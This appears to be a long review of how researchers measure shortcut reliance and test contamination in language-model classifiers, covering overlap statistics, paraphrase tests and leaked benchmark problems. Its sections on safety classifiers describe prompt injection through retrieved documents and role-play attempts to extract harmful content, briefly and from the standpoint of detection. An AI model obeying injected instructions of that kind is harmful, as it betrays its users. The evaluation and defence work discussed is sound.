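Unlike BLEU, this comparison takes the right answer into account. When the correct option has the more common phrases, a model could choose it just because it is familiar. All four models tended to do better on items with scores above the median. The gap reached 20 per cent on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge, but was small on grammar tests.

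Ruzzetti and colleagues then kept the models fixed and replaced nouns and verbs in the test items with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 identified the sense of each word, and a program randomly picked a synonym for that sense. These synonyms were generally rarer in the pre-training data than the original words. The table gives OLMo 7B's accuracy in per cent and the range of relative drops across the four models.

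| Task | Original | With synonyms | Relative drop, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: predict the last word of a passage | 70.8 | 54.0 | 23.6–27.1% |
| PIQA: choose the practical solution | 79.2 | 64.6 | 16.3–18.5% |
| COPA: choose the likelier cause or effect | 85.0 | 65.0 | 20.3–27.5% |
| WinoGrande: work out what a pronoun refers to | 69.1 | 62.3 | 7.2–9.9% |
| Grammar: determiner and noun | 94.7 | 83.1 | 12.2–13.0% |
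| Grammar: subject and verb | 89.7 | 76.0 | 14.4–15.6% |
| Grammar: verb and its arguments | 82.1 | 70.1 | 12.8–14.8% |

The paper gives OLMo 1B's original accuracy on an eighth task, which tests reflexive pronouns, as 75.9 per cent in one place and 99.2 per cent in another.

These are large drops. Random guessing scores 50 per cent on COPA, so the synonyms removed more than half of OLMo 7B's advantage over guessing. The team concludes that the models rely too much on familiar wording, especially in tasks that need knowledge of the world.

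Some of the drop probably has other causes. In the paper's example from LAMBADA, the last word of the passage, which the model has to predict, changes from "registration" to "enrollment". Even a reader who understood the passage perfectly might reasonably choose the more common word. Replacing only verbs still lowered LAMBADA accuracy by 9 to 11 per cent, so replaced nouns at the ends of passages can't explain the whole drop.

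Some synonyms also changed the meaning or sounded odd. "The woman was arrested" became "The woman was collared", and exploring a museum became searching it. To check the rewrites, the team used Llama 3.1 to compare 50 pairs from each subtask, and it labelled about 95 per cent as having the same meaning. But the same base model had helped choose the synonyms, and the team had instructed it not to penalise unusual words. Even if the figure is right, changed meanings could account for a large part of the 4 to 7 percentage point drop on WinoGrande, but they could not account for the drops of 12 to 22 points on PIQA and COPA.

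The popularity score doesn't explain every result either. Among the COPA items that OLMo 7B got right at first and wrong after rewording, the average score fell from 8.46 to 2.87. For the test of subjects and verbs, it fell only from 1.52 to 1.34, because the phrases in the original sentences were already uncommon. Accuracy still fell by 15 per cent, possibly because of rarer single words or awkward combinations.

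Ruzzetti and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the test items. They measured how well each model could complete an item from its first half and how predictable the whole item was to the model. A statistical model that used these measures to predict which answers would be correct did about as well as one that always predicted "correct". Verbatim memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain the models' performance.

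The results are compatible with those of Bakman and colleagues because both studies found that rewording had a partial effect. It weakened context confusion in several settings but did not remove it, and it made the pre-trained models less accurate, though still better than chance. The tasks in the two studies required different knowledge. A model can give bad privacy advice after recognising only the general kind of question, but it has to know what rare verbs mean to choose between two sentences that contain them. The quality of the rewording also differed, because GPT-5.6-Luna could rephrase a whole question naturally, while the WordNet program replaced words one at a time.

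### Sentence patterns that word counts miss

A paraphrase can replace most of the words in a question and still keep its grammatical pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models learn to associate such patterns with particular subject areas. They describe each pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as verb, adverb, verb, and call it a *syntactic template*.

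The team fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements of fact. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a person's occupation, had its own template. Statements about countries read like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The templates were equally vague about how the two things were related, so their wording didn't indicate the kind of fact.

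In the test, the models had to supply the second name. The team reworded each template in four ways:

- **Synonyms:** "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to".
- **Antonyms:** "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with".
- **Random words:** nonsense with the same parts of speech, such as "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under".
- **Paraphrase:** a similar meaning with a different sentence structure.

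The team also asked for each fact using a template for a different kind of fact. The table shows the accuracy of the instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter model.

| Wording | Usual template | Another fact's template |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Word overlap predicts these results poorly. Accuracy was almost unchanged on the synonym version, which shares no four-word sequence with the training template and so has a BLEU score of 0 against it without smoothing. Accuracy dropped by more than half when the test used a template borrowed from another kind of fact, even though that template was taken directly from the training data. Computing BLEU on parts of speech instead of words would give the synonym version a score of 100, because its part-of-speech sequence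 is identical to the training template's.

Larger models were more accurate on paraphrases of the usual template, with the smallest instruction-trained model scoring 0.53 and the middle one 0.75. But accuracy fell by 0.41 to 0.54 for all three models when the exact wording came from another kind of fact.

The experiment shows that the models used something about the form of the sentence, but it is debatable whether this was a shortcut. The wording was deliberately vague, so only the template indicated which fact the question was about. When the team combined "Catalonia" with a template for saying what kind of thing something is, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "province". The team expected "Spain" and counted this as an error, but the model had used the only clue its training provided.

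The sequence of parts of speech alone was also not enough, since accuracy collapsed when random words filled the same pattern. The synonym and training versions also share function words, as in "to have a", and the models may have relied on those together with the general meaning. The antonym version does not fully reverse the meaning, since lacking a detachment is close to having a connection.

If most negative film reviews in the training data were questions, such as "Who thought this was funny?", a classifier could learn to associate questions with the negative label. Replacing the nouns and verbs in the test reviews would lower their word overlap with the training data but leave this cue in place.

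### What else rewording can change

A drop in accuracy after rewording may mean that the model has lost a cue it relied on, but the new question may also be harder, less natural or different in meaning. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two 7-billion-parameter models answered fewer school science questions correctly after paraphrasing. He regards this as consistent with both leaked test questions and reliance on surface cues. The drop alone does not show whether the cause was leaked questions, surface cues or paraphrased questions that were harder to answer.

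Counting both the answers that become wrong after paraphrasing and those that become right helps separate memorisation from sensitivity to phrasing. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes get a question wrong in its original wording and right after paraphrasing. Memorising the original can't explain these gains, so the paper argues that sensitivity to phrasing can look like the effect of a leaked test. However, random effects of phrasing wouldn't explain a lower average score, because gains and losses would tend to balance.

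The length of a test question can also change the result. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studies models that misbehave in many situations after training on a narrow harmful task, and reports that lengthening the test prompts was enough to substantially change the measured rate of misbehaviour. Researchers who compare original questions with longer paraphrases may therefore mistake an effect of length for an effect of shared wording.

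In multiple-choice tests, rewording only some of the options introduces a new difference between them. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing only the correct answer inflated scores by 5 to 9 points, and recommends paraphrasing every option.

An unchanged score is also ambiguous. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how language models use stored information about their users, paraphrased 50 cases in which a model might bring up something irrelevant to the conversation. The failure rate went from 36 to 34 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68 to 76 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The paper concludes that brittle surface cues do not drive the failures. But these changes are differences of one and four answers, and a test with only 50 cases could easily miss a moderate effect.

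A classifier can keep a high score after rewording because a surface cue survives. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines programs that identify the step at which an AI system's work went wrong. A text classifier found the right step in all 285 records, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 found it in about 60 per cent. After another model paraphrased the reasoning at the faulty step, the classifier still scored 95.8 per cent. It scored 98.9 per cent in a control test that paraphrased the preceding step instead, so the wording of the faulty step made only a small difference. These scores suggest that the classifier relied on some regularity in the records that paraphrasing did not remove.

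A small drop in accuracy on altered text does not prove that a classifier understands the text, because surface-based classifiers can also withstand changes that upset more sophisticated ones. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) compares a fine-tuned language model with a classifier based on TF-IDF, a weighted count of terms, on a task with twelve topics. Altering 15 per cent of the characters reduced the language model's accuracy from 92.8 to 77.4 per cent, but the TF-IDF classifier's only from 88.2 to 87.7 per cent. Putting the text in capitals lowered the language model's accuracy by 16 points and did not affect the TF-IDF classifier's.

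Average accuracy can also hide a shortcut. For the film-review classifier that relies on "not", rewording "not good" as "poor" removes a cue that led to the right answer, so accuracy may fall. Rewording "not bad" as "decent" removes a cue that led to the wrong answer, so accuracy may rise. These effects can cancel out in a test set with both kinds of review. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the two groups separately or by using a test set in which the cue always points to the wrong label.

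## Low overlap as reassurance: safety filters and contamination checks

Many researchers report low overlap between training and test data to show that a good score doesn't come from surface matching. How reassuring this is depends on what they want to rule out. Suppose the training set contains the negative review "the acting was not good". A word-for-word copy in the test set has a Jaccard similarity of 1, so any overlap check will find it. The paraphrase "dreadful performances throughout" has a similarity of 0, so a check would miss it even though it has the same content. The unrelated positive review "i could not stop laughing" shares only "not" with the training review, which gives a similarity of 0.11, but a classifier that treats "not" as a sign of a negative review will still get it wrong.

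Low overlap between training and test data is fair evidence that test examples were not copied verbatim. It is weak evidence against leaked content, which can be paraphrased, although a paraphrase usually keeps some of the original wording. It is even weaker evidence against shortcuts, because a shortcut can be a single word or something other than a word.

### Alarming words in harmless prompts

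Developers often screen prompts to a language model with a separate classifier that labels each one safe or unsafe. Words such as "kill" are an obvious potential shortcut because they are common in unsafe prompts, but they also occur in harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) present LEG, a small classifier that labels a prompt and marks the words that explain the label. They trained it separately on three public datasets and tested each resulting classifier on all three. When the training and test data came from different datasets, they checked how new the wording was by finding each test prompt's highest Jaccard similarity to any training prompt, ignoring stop words. They called similarities below 0.3 low and 0.7 or more high. The table gives the percentage of test prompts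 in each band, along with the F1 score of the largest version of LEG.

| Training set | Test set | Below 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 and above | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 92.7 | 7.2 | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| AEGIS2.0 | ToxicChat0124 | 78.8 | 18.4 | 2.8 | 70.0 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.9 | 81.6 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat0124 | 78.9 | 19.0 | 2.0 | 61.7 |
| ToxicChat0124 | AEGIS2.0 | 88.6 | 11.2 | 0.3 | 78.0 |
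| ToxicChat0124 | WildGuardMix | 99.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 67.5 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that most test prompts share little wording with the training data and that the datasets are therefore suitable for testing robustness. This is fair for five of the six rows. In the third row, 10.2 per cent of the test prompts are near copies of training prompts, with a similarity of at least 0.9. WildGuardMix combines several public collections, and some prompts may have ended up in both datasets.

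The similarity figures are a poor guide to how well the classifier will do. ToxicChat0124 is about equally similar to AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix, but F1 on it is 8 points higher after training on AEGIS2.0.

A separate test comes closer to measuring shortcut reliance. Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG on harmless prompts from the XSTest benchmark that contain alarming words, and counted how many it wrongly flagged as unsafe. After training on AEGIS2.0, the middle-sized version flagged 40.0 per cent and the largest flagged 22.0 per cent. The figures were 5.6 and 1.6 per cent after training on WildGuardMix, and 6.8 and 11.2 per cent after training on ToxicChat0124.

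The versions trained on AEGIS2.0 therefore appear to rely much more on alarming words than those trained on WildGuardMix, a difference the similarity table does not show. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG uses context instead of relying on superficial cues, which fits the WildGuardMix versions far better than the AEGIS2.0 ones. However, a classifier that flags too many prompts of every kind would also do badly on XSTest, so the result would be more conclusive if compared with the false-positive rate on harmless prompts without alarming words.

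Islam and Surdeanu also masked the words that LEG had most confidently marked as unsafe. When the largest version was trained and tested on AEGIS2.0, masking one word lowered its F1 from 87.8 to 66.1, and masking three lowered it to 37.8. The classifier depends on a few words, but these are not necessarily shortcuts. In a request for help hacking into someone's account, "hacking" is part of what makes the prompt unsafe.

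In another experiment, they removed four topics from the WildGuardMix training data and tested LEG on unsafe prompts about those topics. F1 fell by no more than one point on three of them, including fraud and violence, but it fell from 87.3 to 62.2 on copyright violations. They take this as a sign that LEG doesn't memorise topic-specific words. But many alarming words appear in several topics, so LEG could have learned them from the remaining prompts.

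LEG's training gives extra weight to errors on words used in their usual sense, such as "kill" in an unsafe prompt, but not to errors on the exceptions. This could encourage keyword shortcuts, and Schuster and colleagues weighted errors the opposite way when they debiased FEVER. LEG still wrongly flagged fewer XSTest prompts than a similar classifier without this weighting in four of six comparisons, and tied in one. The other classifier also lacked LEG's training on individual words, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

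### A template repeated in different documents

Some AI assistants retrieve documents to help answer a question. In an attack called *prompt injection*, someone can hide instructions in such a document. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small language model to detect these attacks from the user's question and the retrieved text. The model caught 99.4 per cent of malicious texts in the test set and wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of safe ones.

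A larger language model had generated both the training and the test data, so Rai checked whether the test texts were near-copies of training texts. Rai found that 79.9 per cent of the 4-grams in the malicious test texts never occurred in the malicious training texts. Rai also compared each test text with the most similar training text of the same attack type. The average Jaccard similarity between their sets of 4-grams was 0.060, and the highest was 0.390.

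These figures are good evidence against near-copies. But in the most similar pair, a paper abstract and an unrelated list of symptoms contained the same attack template. Rai explains that the generator drew its attacks from a limited set of techniques and varied the documents surrounding them.

A template can be a reliable cue while barely raising the similarity score. If two 100-word documents share only a 10-word template, they have 7 of 187 distinct 4-grams in common, assuming no 4-gram repeats within a document. Their similarity is 0.037, lower than the average Rai found. A detector could therefore learn to recognise a handful of templates and do very well on a test set with low overlap. It would then miss attacks phrased in other ways, and might flag a security manual that quotes one of the templates.

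A keyword filter caught only 68.8 per cent of the attacks, and Rai argues from this that the task isn't trivially easy. But the filter used hand-written rules. A word-count classifier trained on the same data would better test how well surface cues alone can detect attacks, and none of the six systems compared was one.

Another test used 120 pairs of documents that share a sentence, which is harmless in one and malicious in the other. The detector labelled both documents correctly in 75.0 per cent of pairs, compared with 17.5 per cent for the keyword filter and 54.2 per cent for a public classifier whose only input is the document. The shared sentence alone can't explain these successes, but the text around it differs and may contain other cues. On the main test set, the detector caught 98.7 per cent of attacks without the user's question, so most of the evidence it used was in the document.

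Rai also tested the detector on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, an outside benchmark whose malicious texts state false facts but contain no instructions. The detector flagged two (0.7 per cent), while the same model had flagged 14.3 per cent before training. Rai treats this as a limit of the detector's scope, which is reasonable because it was built to find instructions. The drop also suggests that training narrowed what the detector picks up to the form those instructions take.

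### The same attacks in Russian and English

An overlap check can also give a low figure because it compares texts in different languages. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a safety classifier trained on 464,092 Russian and English texts. After training, the researchers checked which test items matched a training text exactly or shared most of their word sequences with one. At least 27.1 per cent of the 4,417 attacks in a Russian prompt-injection test had such a match, but the figure for an English translation of the same attacks was 0.07 per cent.

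Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge that the low English figure doesn't mean the classifier had never seen these attacks, since the two test sets have the same content. A model trained in both languages may apply what it learned from Russian examples to English ones.

The classifier caught 99.9 per cent of the Russian attacks and 88 per cent of the English ones. The leaked items do not necessarily explain the difference, because Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a rival classifier of the same size, had a larger gap, catching 89.4 per cent in Russian and 73 per cent in English. Removing the overlapping items changed the Russian result by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is unsurprising because the classifier had missed only four Russian attacks. Oblakov and colleagues still advise against treating the Russian score as an independent measure.

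Their audit includes a useful control that many overlap reports lack. They inserted test items into the training data and confirmed that the search found them, even when a fifth of the text was cut off. They also recalculated scores on other benchmarks after removing the overlap. In Aegis-2.0, 21.3 per cent of the test prompts overlapped with the training data, but removing the 199 exact matches left F1 at 82.3. This suggests that memorising those prompts hardly helped, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts.

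Another of their results shows that low overlap can say little about how a classifier will behave on new data. Their main Russian development set had almost no overlap with the training data, and the classifier wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of its safe replies. On a small test set that the team held back until the end, it wrongly flagged 40 of 71 safe replies (56.3 per cent). These replies continued a role-play that a user had started in an attempt to get harmful content. The classifier may have learned to treat that style as a sign of harm, but the team did not test this.

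### Pairs that differ in intent

Developers can build training data in which alarming words don't predict the label, instead of measuring wording afterward. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents safety classifiers trained largely on synthetic prompts. For each narrow kind of harmful request, its developers generated a counterpart on the same topic that used much of the same vocabulary for a harmless purpose. For example, a request for help with arson might be paired with a question about how fire investigators detect accelerants. These are counterfactual pairs in a loose sense, since the two prompts can differ by more than a small edit.

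The source data contain 155,769 such harmless counterparts. They are meant to make "accelerant" appear under both labels, not to reduce overlap with a test set. The two added reviews did the same for "not" in the film-review example.

The pairs may introduce other cues. The developers wrote the harmless counterparts from nine angles, including legal, historical, statistical and journalistic ones, and based them on real cases, laws and institutions, so a classifier could learn that a mention of a statute means a prompt is safe. To reduce the risk of such cues, the developers applied the same role-play frames and formatting changes to harmful and harmless prompts.

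The developers had already seen a shortcut arise in this way. In an early version, they translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, and the classifier learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. Because the cue was the script itself, this could have happened even if the sentence shared no words with the harmful training prompts. The developers then translated both prompts in each pair.

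*HaloGuard 1.0* also keeps each harmful prompt in the same split as its harmless counterpart, its translations and all its other variants to prevent leaks. If a harmful prompt were in the training set and its harmless counterpart in the test set, the test might partly measure whether the classifier recognised the topic. A search for matching text can't reliably find related prompts, but developers who generate their own data can record which prompts are related.

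The smaller of the two classifiers has an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks and wrongly flags 4.3 per cent of safe prompts. These averages don't show how much the pairs contributed, because the training data also include ordinary harmless prompts, disguised attacks and translations.

### Looking for leaked mathematics problems

Contamination checks look for test items that have leaked into the training data. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* describes a 2022 check that used BLEU. The Minerva team chose 100 problems that the model had solved and on which its repeated attempts agreed most, since the model was most likely to have memorised these. The team then read the 250 documents with the highest BLEU scores among the mathematical web pages in the training data. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems. The search compared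 the problems with chunks of training text, which were 500 characters long according to the main text but 500 words long according to an appendix.

This is a sensible use of BLEU because the team used the score only to choose which documents people would read. The search could still miss a reworded leaked problem, because its score might be too low to reach the top 250. The team therefore also tested the model by changing the wording or the numbers in 20 problems it had solved. The model was not clearly more accurate on the original versions, although a sample of 20 could reveal only a large effect.

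The team also used BLEU to compare the model's solutions with the official ones. For 160 of 5,000 test problems, at least one correct solution scored 80 or more, and these solutions tended to be short. Accuracy did not drop much when the team discarded the solutions most similar to the official ones. The model's success therefore did not come mainly from reproducing official solutions, though it could have memorised answers from pages with different working.

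Later searches of other mathematical training data did find leaked problems. *Llemma* (2023) reports that about 7 per cent of the test problems in MATH, the same benchmark, and 0.6 per cent of the official solutions share a 30-gram with a document in an open collection of mathematical text. Of 100 matches the researchers inspected, 49 led to a page with a different solution but the same answer. They call their figures a lower bound because the search doesn't account for rephrasing. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) also notes that people post reworded versions of problems online, and that these are hard to detect.

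*Augmenting Math Word Problems via Iterative Question Composing* (2024) draws a stronger conclusion from the same kind of search. It reports 44 matches of 30-grams between its synthetic training solutions and the MATH test solutions, compared with 168 between MATH's own training and test sets. All but one of the 44 came from similar steps in solutions to different problems. The paper concludes that this almost rules out memorised test solutions. The 168 matches are a useful baseline, but the search can't rule out leaked solutions that were reworded, because these need not share 30 consecutive tokens with the originals.

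### Duplicates in other words

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how many such leaks a text search misses. They define a *semantic duplicate* as a training item that is worded differently from a test item but whose solution would be enough to solve it, and they call training on such items *soft contamination*.

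They searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3, covering a 1 per cent sample of the pre-training text and all the data used for later training. A separate model converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and they found the training texts whose embeddings were closest to each test item's. Language models then judged whether the pairs were duplicates.

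Standard filters caught few of the duplicates. One that looks for shared 13-grams removed 6.09 per cent of the duplicates for CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and 0.10 per cent of those for MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. All the tested methods combined removed 10.87 per cent for CodeForces and 0.57 per cent for MBPP. The filters may catch a larger share in raw data, because Olmo 3's developers had already tried to remove test items and may have removed the duplicates that were easiest to detect.

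Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate among its 100 closest matches in each training dataset, as did 75.9 per cent of CodeForces problems in the search as a whole. These figures are sensitive to errors by the model that judged whether pairs were duplicates. In a check against human labels, the first judging model wrongly accepted up to 5.5 per cent of non-duplicate pairs. At that rate, if the errors were independent, more than 99 per cent of problems would appear to have a duplicate after 100 comparisons even if none existed. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors.

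The figures for the single closest match, about 90 per cent for MBPP and 28.4 per cent for CodeForces, avoid most of this problem. Soft contamination is therefore clearly widespread for simple exercises that many people have written about, such as flattening a nested list. Its extent for contest problems is less certain. The estimates could also be too low, because the judge tends to miss some true duplicates.

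The search also found that at least 49.5 per cent of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which Olmo 3's developers had reported a score, occurred word for word in the data for the last stage of training. The developers have since fixed this. So even a simple overlap check is useful, as long as it covers every stage of training.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark and testing it on both halves. The table gives percentage accuracy on MBPP and MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. Ranges cover different kinds of duplicate or sources of similar text.

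| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, duplicated half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, duplicated half | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | – | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | – | 48.8 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR by about 20 points, as much as exact copies did. They barely helped on ZebraLogic, where one kind lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The standard errors for MBPP are about 3.4 points, so the smaller differences on that benchmark could be due to chance.

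The MuSR gain was just as large on the half without duplicates, so knowing particular answers can't explain it. The model must have learned something general about these mysteries, such as how their clues fit together or how to set out an answer. The team calls this *shallow generalisation* because accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that benchmark, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence that the skill doesn't transfer. Some of the gain may also reflect practice in the reasoning style of Claude Opus 4.5, which produced the training answers.

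A second experiment used a smaller share of duplicates. The team estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, then applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates. Compared with ordinary training, ten passes through this data raised the accuracy of three models by 9.9 to 11.4 points on the half without duplicates and by 13.2 to 16.9 points on the half with them. The rate may be too high for MuSR, since the search had found no natural duplicates of its mysteries.

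These experiments used language models that write out their reasoning, so the size of the effects may not carry over to classifiers. Only 3 to 6 points of the gain were specific to mysteries with a duplicate in the training data. A perfect filter for duplicates of test items would remove those points, but most of the gain would probably remain if other mysteries of the same type stayed in the training data.

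## Tests that measure the model's reliance directly

To find out whether train-test BLEU indicates shortcut reliance, researchers would have to compare it with measurements of the classifier itself. For example, they could measure how closely a debiased model agrees with a deliberately biased one, or how much its answers change after paraphrasing. There are several other measurements, and each can be misleading for different reasons.

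### Matched groups of test examples

One approach is to collect test examples that contain a shortcut and split them by whether it points to the right answer. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Elron Bandel, Yoav Goldberg and Yanai Elazar call the difference in accuracy the HEUR score:

HEUR = accuracy where the heuristic is right − accuracy where it is wrong

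Suppose a film-review classifier labels 95 per cent of the negative reviews containing "not" correctly, but only 40 per cent of the positive ones. Its HEUR score is the difference, 55. A classifier that always follows the shortcut scores 100, and one that ignores it should score about 0.

The three researchers applied the score to within-example overlap. They trained models on MNLI and tested them on pairs from HANS in which the premise and hypothesis share most of their words. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs. The table gives median results from six training runs.

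| Model | Passes through training data | MNLI accuracy | HANS, heuristic right | HANS, heuristic wrong | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
| BERT large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
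| RoBERTa base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 |

Larger models and longer training gave lower HEUR scores, while ordinary accuracy barely changed. The pattern was less regular in paraphrase detection, where the larger version of a model sometimes scored higher. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but the table shows that overlap statistics can't account for differences between models trained and tested on the same data. All eight classifiers have the same train-test BLEU score, but their HEUR scores range from 4.2 to 93.7.

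The HEUR score requires a known shortcut and enough labelled examples of both kinds. It can also fall for the wrong reason, because a model that guessed at random would have a perfect score of 0. BERT base's score drops from 93.7 to 18.5 with longer training, but its average accuracy over the two HANS groups is under 53 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

A high score is ambiguous too. Every pair in this test has high overlap, so a classifier that always predicts "entailment" scores 100 without using overlap. A control group solves this problem. Ravuru and Srivastava look at examples where a cue points to the wrong label, and check whether the classifier predicts that label more often than when the cue is absent.

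### Editing the cue out of the text

Examples with and without a cue may also differ in other respects, so Ravuru and Srivastava use this comparison only as a first screen before the editing test that they ran on MNLI. GPT-4o removes the cue with a small edit that leaves the correct label unchanged, and they measure the effect on the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue:

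Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

If removing a cue lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 0.90 to 0.75, the change in probability, Δp, is −0.15. Under this test, a classifier counts as relying on the cue if the average Δp is below −0.03 and statistically significant.

For sentiment, this test gave very different results from the data statistics. In each of two film-review datasets, Ravuru and Srivastava found ten features that raised the odds of a label about fivefold on average. Thirteen of the 20 occurred often enough to test, and BERT relied on none of them. The average Δp was −0.003 on one dataset and −0.007 on the other. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because the task is about words of praise and blame.

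The result is weaker evidence about BERT than it looks, because an edit that removes "brilliant" from a positive review has to express the praise some other way, and a classifier that only matches words against a list of compliments could also pass. The edits can also introduce other changes. Of 100 accepted edits that were checked, 94 kept the correct label. When several cues occurred together, GPT-4o removed them together, so Δp can overstate the effect of any one cue.

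### Surface-only baselines and reversed cues

A surface-only baseline shows how much of a benchmark a simple classifier can solve from surface features. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, built one for TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. The version they used has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. Their classifier used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and saw only six features of each answer:

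- whether it begins with a negation, such as "No"
- how many negation words it contains
- what share of its words are hedges, such as "probably"
- how many words it has
- how long its words are on average
- what proportion of its words are distinct.

This classifier labelled 68.9 per cent of the answers correctly without seeing the questions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most of the signal came from negation, and accuracy fell to 58.2 per cent without the two negation features. The word "nothing" occurred in 61 true answers and no false ones. Namjoo and colleagues point out that relying on negation is partly legitimate, because a question about a misconception often calls for a denial.

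The figure of 68.9 per cent describes the benchmark, not the classifiers trained on it. To test whether such classifiers use these cues, the team trained nine on TruthfulQA, each a logistic regression on a language model's internal representations, and tested them on two new sets of 131 questions. One set reversed the cues, so that true answers were plain statements of seven to ten words, while false answers were longer, began with a negation and contained a hedge. For a question about juice cleanses, the true answer is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets", and the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". In the other set, a language model wrote the answers naturally.

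The table gives the percentage of questions for which each classifier chose the true answer. The last column is for classifiers trained on a cleaned version of TruthfulQA.

| Classifier | Natural answers | Reversed cues | Reversed cues, cleaned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.4 | 26.7 | 45.0 |
| BGE-large | 64.9 | 34.4 | 45.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 64.1 | 42.7 | 63.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1 | 43.5 | 58.0 |
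| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67.9 | 47.3 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.1 | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.4 | 58.8 | 63.4 |
| ModernBERT-base | 53.4 | 61.8 | 73.3 |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 64.1 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Six surface features only | 59.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The surface-only classifier got every reversed question wrong, which confirms that the reversal worked. None of the other classifiers scored close to zero, so they all used other information as well. Five of the nine scored below 50 per cent, most likely because the cues misled them, the Llama classifier most of all. The classifier built on BGE-Multi-Gemma2 scored about the same on both sets, although it had trained on the same 790 pairs.

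The first two columns are not a clean comparison because the reversed set contains yes-or-no questions about misconceptions, while the natural set contains open questions about neutral facts. Some of the false answers in the reversed set are also convoluted. The natural set has surface cues too. The six features alone score 59.5 per cent on it, so a score of 64 does not demonstrate much beyond them.

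Comparing the last two columns avoids these problems, because the test stays the same and only the training data change. Namjoo and colleagues cleaned the data by removing the pairs that most reinforced the surface cues. In the 476 pairs that remained, the six features identified only 52.2 per cent of answers correctly. Eight of the nine classifiers then did better on the reversed set, five of them significantly. The smaller training set can't explain the gains, because accuracy averaged over the nine classifiers was 58.5 per cent with the cleaned pairs but 42.9 with 476 pairs chosen at random, compared with 48.6 with all the data.

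Since any deletion tends to lower BLEU, someone tracking the score might have credited random deletion with debiasing, though only the targeted deletion helped.

A dataset can contain shortcuts even when the baseline score is low, because the six features don't capture other kinds of cues, including any that depend on the question and the answer together.

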